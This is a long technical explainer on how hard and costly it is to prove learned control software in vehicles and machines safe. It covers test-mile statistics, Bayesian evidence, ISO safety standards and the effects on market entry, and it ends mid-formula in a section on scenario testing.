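# The cost of proving physical AI safe, and its effect on who can enter hardware markets

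## What is safety-critical physical AI, and what has to be proved before it is sold?

Physical AI is learned software that senses its surroundings and controls a machine that moves or acts in the world. The term covers self-driving cars and trucks, warehouse and factory robots, mining and farm machinery, and many military systems. "Learned" means that developers trained at least one part of the software, the learned component, on data such as a large set of labelled camera images. That component's behaviour comes from the training rather than from rules the developers wrote out.

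Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people. Aircraft controls and reactor shutdown systems were safety-critical long before machine learning, and some of them are extremely reliable. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give commercial jets as an example in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). At the 2022 accident rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

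A company that puts learned software in control of such a machine has to persuade regulators, customers, courts or its own engineers that the machine is safe. The validation burden is the work, time and money the company spends on showing this, whether the law or customers require it or the company does it out of caution. A large enough burden may determine which firms can compete in hardware markets and how soon their machines reach the public.

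### Three machines and a chatbot

Kodiak AI, a US developer of self-driving trucks, had 35 trucks running with nobody in the cab by the middle of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). They work in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, fits sensors and computers to existing excavators so that they dig without an operator. In *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*, Obando (2026) reported that these excavators were working for the contractors Sundt and Zachry. A third example is a military drone that uses learned software to recognise a vehicle on the ground and then follows or attacks it.

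All three differ from a chatbot first in the harm a single error can do. A chatbot's wrong sentence can hurt people, as the National Academies committee acknowledges, but usually only after somebody has read it and acted on it. A self-driving truck turns without anyone reviewing its steering first. A loaded American semi-truck can weigh 36 tonnes, and failing to detect a pedestrian at highway speed would probably kill that person. An excavator bucket can crush a worker or cut a gas main, and a drone can strike the wrong vehicle.

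These errors can also be impossible to undo, whereas a chatbot's user can ask again. A crew can pay to refill a hole dug in the wrong place, but it cannot reverse an injury, and a drone operator cannot call back a weapon that has already hit. The excavator is unusual because even its correct actions permanently change the ground that its software must interpret before the next scoop.

Software firms can also release a chatbot early and correct it later, since the model usually runs on their own servers and a new version reaches every user at once. Machines are harder to update. Peter Ludwig, a co-founder of Applied Intuition, which sells software to makers of vehicles and other machines, said in Latent Space's April 2026 podcast episode *Physical AI that Moves the World* that most vehicle makers almost never send out updates. Those that do tend to change a single module, such as the display,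 and a change to the parts that control the vehicle means a visit to the dealer. A botched update can leave a vehicle unable to run. Applied Intuition sells an operating system meant to solve this, and Ludwig's own Tesla gets an update about once a month, so the obstacle is shrinking. But even when updates are easy to send, each one changes the system that the engineers tested, and they can't patch a fault until someone discovers it, which with a truck may happen through a collision.

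Finally, physical AI can endanger people who did not choose to use it, whereas the person at risk from a chatbot is mostly its user. Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, described Texas drivers sharing the road with autonomous semi-trucks, some of which have no backup driver. Those drivers never chose to take part. The choice is less clear on a building site, where the crew knows the machine is there but the contractor decided to use it. Bedrock's excavators work without barriers around them and, by the company's account in Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026), stop when a person comes too close and stay still until the area is clear. A drone can also endanger civilians underneath it, who, unlike soldiers nearby, have not accepted some danger as part of their work.

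### How safe, and where

No machine is perfectly safe, so engineers work with degrees of safety. The National Academies committee defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe once its risk falls below the tolerable level, which is what society accepts in that setting. The tolerable level for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use, so the maker of the truck and the maker of the drone have different levels to meet. The committee adds that tolerating too much risk reduces safety, while tolerating too little holds back innovation.

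The setting also matters because evidence from one operational design domain does not automatically carry over to another. An operational design domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions an automated system is designed for. Kodiak already runs trucks with no one in the cab in the Permian Basin. It plans to use the same core software for long-haul highway freight, but it still has to assemble separate evidence for the highway before it removes the driver there.

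### One function, four kinds of work

People in the industry often use "validation" for everything a firm does to show that its product is safe. The word covers at least four activities with different purposes. A single function, braking for a pedestrian, is enough to show how they differ.

Suppose the specification for a driverless truck contains this requirement: on a dry road, at up to 50 km/h, the truck must begin full braking within half a second of a pedestrian entering its path. The stopping distance is then

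*d = vt + v²/2a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. If the brakes can slow the truck by 6 metres per second every second, it needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 10 metres from 30 km/h.

**Verification** is checking that a system meets its written specification. Engineers push a dummy into the truck's path on a test track, repeat the event in simulation and measure the delay. They also cut the power to a camera, or corrupt a value in the computer's memory, to see whether a backup still stops the truck. These fault tests are part of functional safety, the discipline of making hazards caused by electronic and software faults acceptably unlikely.

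The half-second is easy to check. Checking that the software recognises pedestrians is much harder, because no engineer wrote down what a pedestrian looks like to the camera. The National Academies committee observes that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. Engineers cannot find the gaps in it by reading the network's millions of parameters, and existing methods have trouble recognising when a new image lies outside what the training covered. The committee contrasts a vision algorithm that labels 97 percent of test pictures correctly with a common target for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The comparison is rough, because the first figure counts wrong labels per picture while the second applies to a whole system, and a truck sees the same pedestrian in many frames and through several sensors. The committee makes a similar point when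 it concludes that engineers have to build a sufficiently safe machine out of learned components that are not good enough by themselves, for example by adding radar or by making the truck slow down when the software reports low confidence.

**Validation** is checking that a system is safe and fit for its actual use, including in situations the specification missed. Suppose the truck is travelling at 50 km/h when a child runs out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead. The truck brakes within half a second, as the requirement demands, but still hits the child. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells advice on such matters, points out that no AI can make a vehicle brake harder than its speed, mass and grip on the road allow. The truck needed a different requirement, to pass parked vans at 30 km/h. Exponent calls this kind of failure functional insufficiency, meaning that nothing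 is broken and the system does what its makers intended, but the outcome is still bad. Validation is largely a search for such cases. Nobody can list them all, so the firm must also decide how much searching is enough, which becomes a calculation about miles driven.

**Certification** is a formal finding, by an authority, an independent body or the maker itself, that a product meets set requirements. Road vehicles fall under two main systems. Under type approval, used in the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the maker can sell vehicles built to it. Under self-certification, used in the United States, the maker declares that its product complies and the authority checks afterwards. In both systems, certification covers only the set requirements. If none of them deals with children behind vans, a truck can meet them all and still hit a child in that position.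 Axios, in *How safe is safe enough?* (2025), described American developers of autonomous vehicles as essentially self-regulated because there were no federal rules on autonomy for them to meet.

**Liability preparation** is the work a firm does so that it can defend itself after an accident. The firm keeps the sensor recordings and test results, and records why its engineers chose half a second and who approved the choice. It also warns buyers that nobody has validated the braking on snow, and agrees in writing with the fleet operator on who is responsible for what. Exponent notes that this division of responsibility shifts with the degree of automation, because a firm can rely heavily on instructions and warnings when a human must supervise the machine, but not when the machine handles its own emergencies. This paperwork doesn't shorten the stopping distance, although writing down the reasons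 for a design choice may well help a firm notice a bad one.

A firm usually gathers the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kodiak regularly publishes the share of claims and evidence in its long-haul safety case that it considers materially complete. That share rose from 84 percent in February 2026 to 93 percent at the end of August, and the company planned to finish the case and launch before the end of the year. The percentage measures how much of the case is complete, not the probability that the truck is safe.

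Kodiak's rival Aurora likewise said in 2025 that it would not run driverless trucks until it had closed its safety case, even though Axios noted that companies could decide for themselves what was safe enough. Firms can therefore do more validation than the law requires, and repealing a rule removes only the work they did because of it.

### What the industry claims

In the Latent Space interview, Qasar Younis, the chief executive of Applied Intuition, said that learned systems can make mistakes when answering questions on a screen, but not when driving the company's driverless trucks in Japan, where "We can't have errors." His co-founder, Ludwig, said that until about ten years ago a car faced a known list of pass-or-fail tests. He gave the example of Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, which checks whether a car brakes by itself for a child who runs into the road. (Euro NCAP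 is a consumer rating, not a regulatory system as Ludwig called it, and a car can legally go on sale without a good score.) With learned systems, Ludwig said, "everything is statistics", and the question becomes "how many nines" of reliability a maker can reach and prove.

Each additional nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. A system that brakes correctly in 99.9 percent of encounters with pedestrians has three nines and fails once in 1,000 encounters, while a system with five nines fails once in 100,000. At that rate, a fleet that meets 100,000 pedestrians a day would still fail about once a day. Ludwig's account therefore corrects Younis's, because errors remain possible at any number of nines and the maker has to show that they are rare enough.

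Ludwig also argued that regulation around the world is often "almost lowest common denominator", and that makers have to exceed it substantially to build good products. Ludwig said the company validates mainly for its own comfort and because its customers care. On this account, governments don't ask for statistical proof, and the company teaches them how to think about it.

Applied Intuition sells a product called Validation Toolset, so its market grows if proof is hard and the legal minimum is too low. But the National Academies committee, which has no tools to sell, agrees with the founders that learned components are statistical by nature and fit badly with older methods of proof. The remark about regulation has weaker support. The committee found that many current safety standards do not directly consider machine learning, which fits Ludwig's description. It also found, though, that standards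 in some fields expressly forbid certain uses of machine learning, so the rules can block makers in those fields.

### From hard proof to few firms

Three terms from economics help explain how the cost of proving safety affects market entry. A fixed cost stays the same however many units a firm sells. The pedestrian tests, for example, cost as much for ten trucks as for ten thousand. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. It can sell its test trucks, but hardly anyone will pay for a safety case about software that nobody will use again. A barrier to entry can mean either a cost or condition that keeps new firms out of a market, or one that new firms must bear and incumbents need not. A validation programme that every firm had to pay for may still keep newcomers out, which would make it a barrier in the first sense only.

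The argument is that proving a learned system safe is expensive because it is hard. Few firms enter the market because this expense is large, fixed and sunk. The safety checks and limited competition then make products arrive later, or safer, or both.

People in the industry readily assert parts of this chain. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *The Biggest Gap in Driverless Trucking Isn’t Tech. It’s Safety Validation* (2026), Stefan Heck of Nauto, which sells fleet-safety technology, argued that proving trucks safe enough may be the industry's hardest challenge. FreightWaves' *Third-party validation* describes outside checks as "a price of entry" for autonomous technology. In its account, the pressure comes more from customers and a nervous public than from law.

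Each step in this argument could be wrong, though. Proving safety could be difficult without being ruinously expensive if simulation is cheap, or if suppliers spread the cost of tools over many customers. Younis, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) argued in *Why Physical AI Is the Next Frontier* that lowering the barrier to building physical AI could bring in new companies, though they were launching a platform that Applied Intuition sells for that purpose. High costs also need not keep firms out if investors will cover them. Bedrock's founders started the company in 2024, and by August 2026, after a period of supervised work, its machines were doing paid digging with nobody in the cab. By then it had raised a little under $400 million, and in October it raised $600 million more. This can be read as proof that a newcomer can enter the market or as a measure of what entry costs, but the totals don't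 separate spending on validation from spending on engineers, sensors and sales. A building site is also an easier place to start than a public highway.

If few firms enter, the cause may be the price of computing or a shortage of engineers rather than validation. The two outcomes at the end of the chain can also both happen. A self-driving truck that arrives three years late may be safer because of the delay, but human drivers will keep killing people during those three years.

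## How much testing would show that a machine is safe enough?

The most direct way to show that a self-driving car is safe is to drive it in ordinary traffic and count the crashes, injuries and deaths. This takes a long time because road deaths are rare per mile, even with human drivers. In 2013 Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used that rate to calculate how much test driving a developer would need.

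By 2015, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Human drivers would average 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of how often the cars would have fatal crashes.

### A test with no deaths

The simplest case is a test in which nobody dies. Suppose the probability of a death is *F* in every mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the others. The reliability *R* = 1 − *F* is then the probability of driving one mile without a death, and the probability of driving *n* miles without one is *Rⁿ*.

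Now suppose that the car is exactly as dangerous as the limit the firm wants to rule out. It could still get through the test by luck, with probability *Rⁿ*. The firm therefore makes the test long enough that such luck is rare. At a confidence level *C*, it accepts a probability of 1 − *C*. Setting *Rⁿ* = 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

*n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)*

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *R* is 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(*R*) is −0.0000000109, so *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

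Because *F* is so small, the formula at 95% confidence is very nearly *n* = 3/*F*, so halving the death rate that the firm wants to demonstrate doubles the distance. The distance falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level car makers sometimes accept when they test components, and rises to 422 million at 99%.

A 95% confidence level means that a car worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a car that passes is 95% likely to be safe. Good cars can also fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would pass only 5% of the time, and even a fleet ten times safer would fail about one time in four. After one death, the firm could continue testing, but to make the same claim it would need about 435 million miles in total with no second death.

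### Measuring the rate, and beating human drivers

Any large fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. Chance variation in a count of *x* deaths is roughly √*x*, so at 95% confidence the relative error is 1.96/√*x*, which falls to 0.2 at 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before reaching 96 deaths, which would take the hundred cars about 400 years.

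Their hardest question was how far a fleet must drive to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. People quote two answers, 5 billion miles and 11 billion, and it is easy to assume that one corrected the other. In fact Kalra and Paddock's original RAND report and the later journal article each contain both. Both come from one formula,

*n = λ(z₁ + z₂)² / (H − λ)²*

where *H* is the human death rate and *λ* the fleet's lower one. The term *z₁* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The term *z₂* depends on the test's power, meaning the probability that the test detects an improvement that really exists.

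Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would average 54 deaths and the safer fleet 43, which is just few enough for the difference to be statistically significant. But 43 is an average, so about half the time the fleet would have more deaths and the test would miss the improvement. A 5-billion-mile test therefore has a power of 50% (*z₂* = 0). Raising the power to 80% (*z₂* = 0.842) takes 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. The larger figure is more useful for planning, since a firm would hardly pay for billions of miles of testing with a 50% chance of missing the improvement. For a fleet only 5% safer than people, the distance is 215 billion miles.

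*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, criticises calculations of this kind for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the 20% case, where the expected counts are 43 and 99, but it does matter for a fleet that is 80% safer than human drivers. The formula then gives 177 million miles, which is too low, because even a test with no deaths takes 275 million.

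The 400-year figure assumes a fleet of 100 cars. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the figure "silly" because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and commercial fleets such as Waymo's now have far more than 100 cars. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place, not whether a vehicle already operating on a large scale has proved safe enough (Strigini 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Jones's 100,000 cars would already be in mass operation, and if they were only as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die while they drove those miles.

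### Counting injuries and crashes instead

More common events require proportionally less test driving. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so a test that counts injuries needs about one seventieth as many miles as one that counts deaths. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results and the time 100 cars would take to drive each distance.

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
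|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than human, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A firm that counts crashes instead of deaths can finish testing within a few years, but it has to assume that fewer crashes mean fewer deaths. Human drivers have about one death for every 174 reported crashes, and software may have a different ratio. For example, a driverless car might crash half as often as human drivers because it avoids the crashes that distracted drivers cause in slow traffic. If its remaining crashes were mostly failures to detect someone at speed, and each was three times as likely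 to kill as the average human crash, its death rate would be 50% above the human rate.

The same doubt applies to disengagements, the moments when a human test driver takes over from the software. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that disengagements measure near-accidents, and that the link between near-accidents and accidents probably breaks down in difficult, rare cases. All three worked at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems that was proposing its own mathematical safety model as the alternative. Their point still holds, because a firm most needs to know about the difficult, rare cases.

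The human benchmark is also less certain for small crashes than for deaths, because people do not report all of them. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that would raise the human figures to 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A driverless car with 250 crashes per 100 million miles would be 32% worse than people using the reported crash rate, but 35% better using the estimated rate. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warned in the same mailing-list discussion that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for example by comparing their cars' performance in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones. The baseline also changes over time. In 1994, the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

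Records can also lump different kinds of failure together. A safety monitor that can override the car's planned move may brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should, but some logs record only that it failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows mathematically that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

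### Giving credit for what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's formulas use only the number of miles driven and the number of events. A firm usually knows more than that before it starts road tests, because it has analysed the design and tested the parts. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to include this knowledge in the calculation.

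In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a statement of how probable each possible failure rate is, and revises it as results come in. The usual objection is that a test with few or no failures barely changes the prior, so the answer depends on details of the prior that nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is at or below our engineering goal." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one leaves the assessor least confident after the test that the machine is safe.

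In their example the goal *ε* is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim to be shown is only that the car is at least as safe as people, whose rate is *p*. If nobody dies in the test, the worst prior divides the assessor's belief between two cars. It puts the stated confidence *θ* on a car that only just meets the goal, and the rest on a car very slightly worse than a human driver. Bayes' theorem then gives, to a close approximation,

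*n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)*

If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal (*θ* = 90%), reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million that the classical method requires. With *θ* at 10%, it takes 476 million. The two methods agree when *θ* is about 50%, so the Bayesian method requires fewer miles only if the assessor already thinks the car is more likely than not to meet the goal. With *θ* at 95%, the formula gives zero miles because the assessor already had the required confidence before the test began.

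The argument therefore depends on what justifies the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate safety subsystem with no learned components, such as one that can only bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Such a subsystem is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. But they also write that nobody has found a way to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the level of safety people now want from cars. Strigini, a co-author, still held in 2025 that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

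The method requires many more miles once people die. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a fleet that has had 43 deaths would have to drive to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. A classical calculation gives about 5 billion miles, while theirs gives 79 billion, even with *θ* at 90%. Their figure is higher because the assessor never stated how far below the goal the death rate might be. The worst prior therefore puts the 90% on a nearly perfect car, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate they considered physically possible. The 43 deaths almost rule out such a car. If that lowest rate were a thousand times higher, the answer would drop to about 45 billion miles, so the result depends on a number whose exact value would be hard to defend.

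Both methods give manageable test distances when the target is less demanding. Zhao and colleagues mention vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, for which one failure in 1,000 miles might be acceptable. With a strong prior, the test would take less than 1,000 miles, compared with about 3,000 by the classical formula. Road vehicles are harder to test in large part because human drivers rarely kill anyone, which sets a demanding target.

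### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem long before developers of self-driving cars did. Aviation authorities commonly require that a system on a civil airliner fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software to such a standard. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait about 114 years.

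Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar figure by Bayesian reasoning. They showed that an observer who starts with no relevant beliefs and watches a system run for *t* hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another *t* hours without failing. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours, the observer must first watch it run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

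Finding and fixing faults during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and each later one takes longer to find and improves the software less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

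Airliners fly without this proof because the certification guidelines for their software require good engineering practice, not a demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that such practice falls far short of proving the failure rate that the aircraft's safety analysis assumes. Airliners have nevertheless turned out to be extremely safe, so a lack of proof beforehand does not mean that a machine is dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini allowed that engineers might well reach the required level, but said they would not know until the aircraft had flown for a very long time. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) judged that their basic message still held after 20 years, but rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. The level of safety a firm can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence the firm can collect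 and how much testing it can afford.

Road vehicles have an easier target than aircraft. At 25 mph, human driving results in about 270 deaths per billion hours, while the aviation standard allows one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The comparison is rough, because one such failure could kill everyone on board, but it explains why a large car fleet might collect enough evidence within years. The advantage disappears if the public expects much more of machines than of people. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues thought it would, and proposed a limit of one death per billion hours, which they translated into 30 billion miles of testing. Driving that distance without a death would give only 63% confidence that the limit had been met, and 95% confidence would take about 90 billion miles.

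### After an update or a move to a new city

All these calculations assume that the last mile of the test carries the same risk as the first. A software update breaks that assumption because the car may behave differently, and if a network has been retrained, nobody can list in advance in which situations. A new city breaks it even if the software stays the same, because the car may meet new situations, such as trams, or meet familiar ones more often, such as glare on wet roads.

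Koopman wrote that every software update "potentially invalidates previous experience", and he suggested that updates might come weekly. At that pace, 100 cars driving nonstop would cover about 420,000 miles on each version. Even Jones's 100,000 cars would cover 12 million, far short of 275 million. Test miles are a fixed cost, but if updates invalidate old miles, the firm has to pay that cost repeatedly.

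Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that if a developer changes a single line of the planning software, "the testing must start all over again", because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

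A record of steady improvement does not show that the latest version is safe. Zhao and colleagues fitted standard models of software improvement to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's road tests. In the better models, the median distance to the next disengagement was consistently 7,000 to 8,000 miles, which is useful for planning tests. But if the latest update had made the car far more dangerous, the estimates would not have reflected this until the next failure.

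These arguments show that old miles cannot prove a new version safe by themselves, but the miles still count as evidence unless the assessor has no idea what the update did. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident from road tests that version 1 meets the target, and 90% confident from other checks that version 2 is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that version 2 meets the target before it has driven a mile.

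Even Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say a firm must repeat its test miles only after changing the planning software, whose decisions affect what other drivers do next. A firm can largely check new perception software against recorded sensor data. Some of the old evidence also still applies if a safety subsystem stays the same across updates, though Zhao and colleagues caution that changes to the learned software can create new kinds of emergency for that subsystem to handle.

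*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence might be worth. It criticises the "all-or-nothing" habit of either reusing such evidence in full or throwing it away. In its example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter, and its developer wants to make a claim about spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9% of driving then, compared with 14% in autumn and winter. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in no more than one in 1,000 driving situations in the new season, and starts out 80% confident that it fails in no more than one in 10,000 in either season.

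After 200 summer situations without a failure, and no winter evidence, the assessor can be 84.4% confident. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would in this example. The benefit levels off because no amount of winter driving can make the assessor surer that summer is no worse than winter.

The figures are illustrative, and the example is favourable because the car moves from harder conditions to easier ones. Kodiak could not easily assume the same when taking its trucks from the oil roads of the Permian Basin to long-haul highways. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also kept the software fixed and left updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad describe methods that count an old version's safe driving as evidence for a new version if the assessor has grounds to believe the new one is an improvement. They also describe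 a way to release a vehicle in stages, so that few people are exposed while confidence is low and each period of safe driving supports a larger release. All these methods still need evidence that the change did no harm, which is hardest to find for a retrained network because its behaviour may have shifted in situations that nobody thought to test.

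## What evidence can stand in for test miles?

A firm needs fewer test miles if it can use what it knows about its vehicle's design, such as which computer commands the brakes and what happens when a camera fails. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW used such knowledge for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. (At Level 3 the driver may look away, but must take over when the system asks.) The paper uses the term "approval trap" for building a car first and then trying to prove it safe by fleet testing alone.

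One of their examples shows how much test data a good design can save. A car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It brakes when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the sensors miss none, one and two. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues put the three failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

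*p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃*

or about 1.1 in 100,000. An assessor who knew nothing about the design would need to watch about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the design saves a factor of about 100.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that once in 10,000 encounters something like heavy spray blinds two sensors together. The car then fails about ten times as often as the formula predicts, but a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such event. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis and study shared causes separately. Other substitutes for test miles similarly reduce the driving a firm needs but require it to justify an assumption.

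### Tracing a requirement to the code

Functional safety is the established way to deal with faults. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Engineers list the ways a fault could hurt someone, rate each hazard, and write requirements strict enough for its rating.

ISO 26262 rates severity from S1 to S3, exposure (how often the situation arises) from E1 to E4, and controllability (how hard it is for people to avert the harm) from C1 to C3. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table. A sum of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. If a truck's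 automatic braking fails in front of a pedestrian but an alert driver can easily brake instead, the sum might be 3 + 4 + 1, or ASIL B. Without a driver, it is 3 + 4 + 3, or ASIL D, the strictest level.

Engineers then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose the brakes must come on if the driving computer sends nothing for 100 milliseconds. An engineer can point to the lines of code that do this. A colleague reviews them, and engineers run one test that covers every line and another in which they unplug the computer on a real truck. An assessor can then follow the requirement through the code, the review and the tests.

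A requirement to detect pedestrians can't be traced to specific lines of code, because no lines describe a pedestrian. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and processing a single picture runs nearly all of it. A test that covers every line therefore shows almost nothing about which pedestrians the network will miss. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) concluded that code reviews and coverage tests "miss the target" for such networks.

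Engineers following ISO 26262 are also expected to fix every error they find. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. Enough testing will always reveal another violation of this requirement.

Even for conventional code, integrity levels and the certification guidelines for airliner software concern how carefully a firm worked, not how often its software fails. A driverless truck still needs functional safety, because its brakes, power supply and computers can fail in the same ways as a conventional truck's. Functional safety is also expensive. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites a cost of over $1,000 per line for NASA's flight software, compared with $10 to $50 for ordinary code. Proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 25 to 30 person-years.

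### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 covers only departures from the specification, which is assumed to be safe. Werling and colleagues point out that if nobody wrote a requirement about potholes, a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448, whose current edition dates from 2022, covers such functional insufficiencies, including that of the truck that braked on time and still hit the child. It also covers foreseeable misuse.

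Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm show how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can treat the same hazard differently. In their example, a car allows hands-free driving only on motorways, but its software mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it and offers the feature there. They rate the hazard 2 each for severity, exposure and controllability (S2, E2 and C2). The total is 6, so ISO 26262 requires nothing beyond quality management. ISO 21448 requires further assessment whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, as they are here. The developer must decide how much risk is acceptable and show that the car stays below that level. BMW's criterion was a positive risk balance, meaning fewer injuries than human drivers cause in the same conditions, with a safety margin.

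ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the learned components. Engineers trace each requirement to data because they cannot trace it to lines of code. If the network must recognise motorway signs in rain, the firm specifies how much rain the training and test images must contain, then checks the images against that specification. The firm must also monitor the network in use and reapprove it after any change before putting it back on the road.

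For the motorway feature, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest that the software should misclassify the road at most once in ten hours, which is once per 1,000 km at 100 km/h. Their example target for the whole car is at most one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. The firm would therefore also need evidence that at least 999 of every 1,000 errors end harmlessly, for example because the driver notices. The two targets are only illustrative, but the gap between them is typical of the problem.

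Werling and colleagues complain that the standards don't explain how to bridge this gap. ISO 21448 calls for breaking the vehicle's target down into targets for its components but "stays vague on how", and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that firms have already done so. The problem is much easier when a driver is watching the road. Werling and colleagues suggest that a lane-keeping system might acceptably fail once in 1,000 hours if the driver can correct it, and a firm can demonstrate that rate on the road. Without the driver, the firm needs people who can do the statistics. The team behind the BMW paper came from the carmaker, two outside engineering firms and the Technical University of Munich.

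### From miles to scenarios

Most miles are uneventful, so a firm can learn more by testing the car in situations where someone is likely to get hurt. One is the unprotected left turn, in which a car turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow.

Engineers begin with a description in words and then add ranges, such as an oncoming car at 30 to 90 km/h and a gap of 2 to 10 seconds. Finally, a computer picks exact values for each test, choosing combinations as often as they occur in real traffic. Werling and colleagues calculate the injury rate from such a scenario as

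*injury rate = λ × p_b × p_c × p_i*

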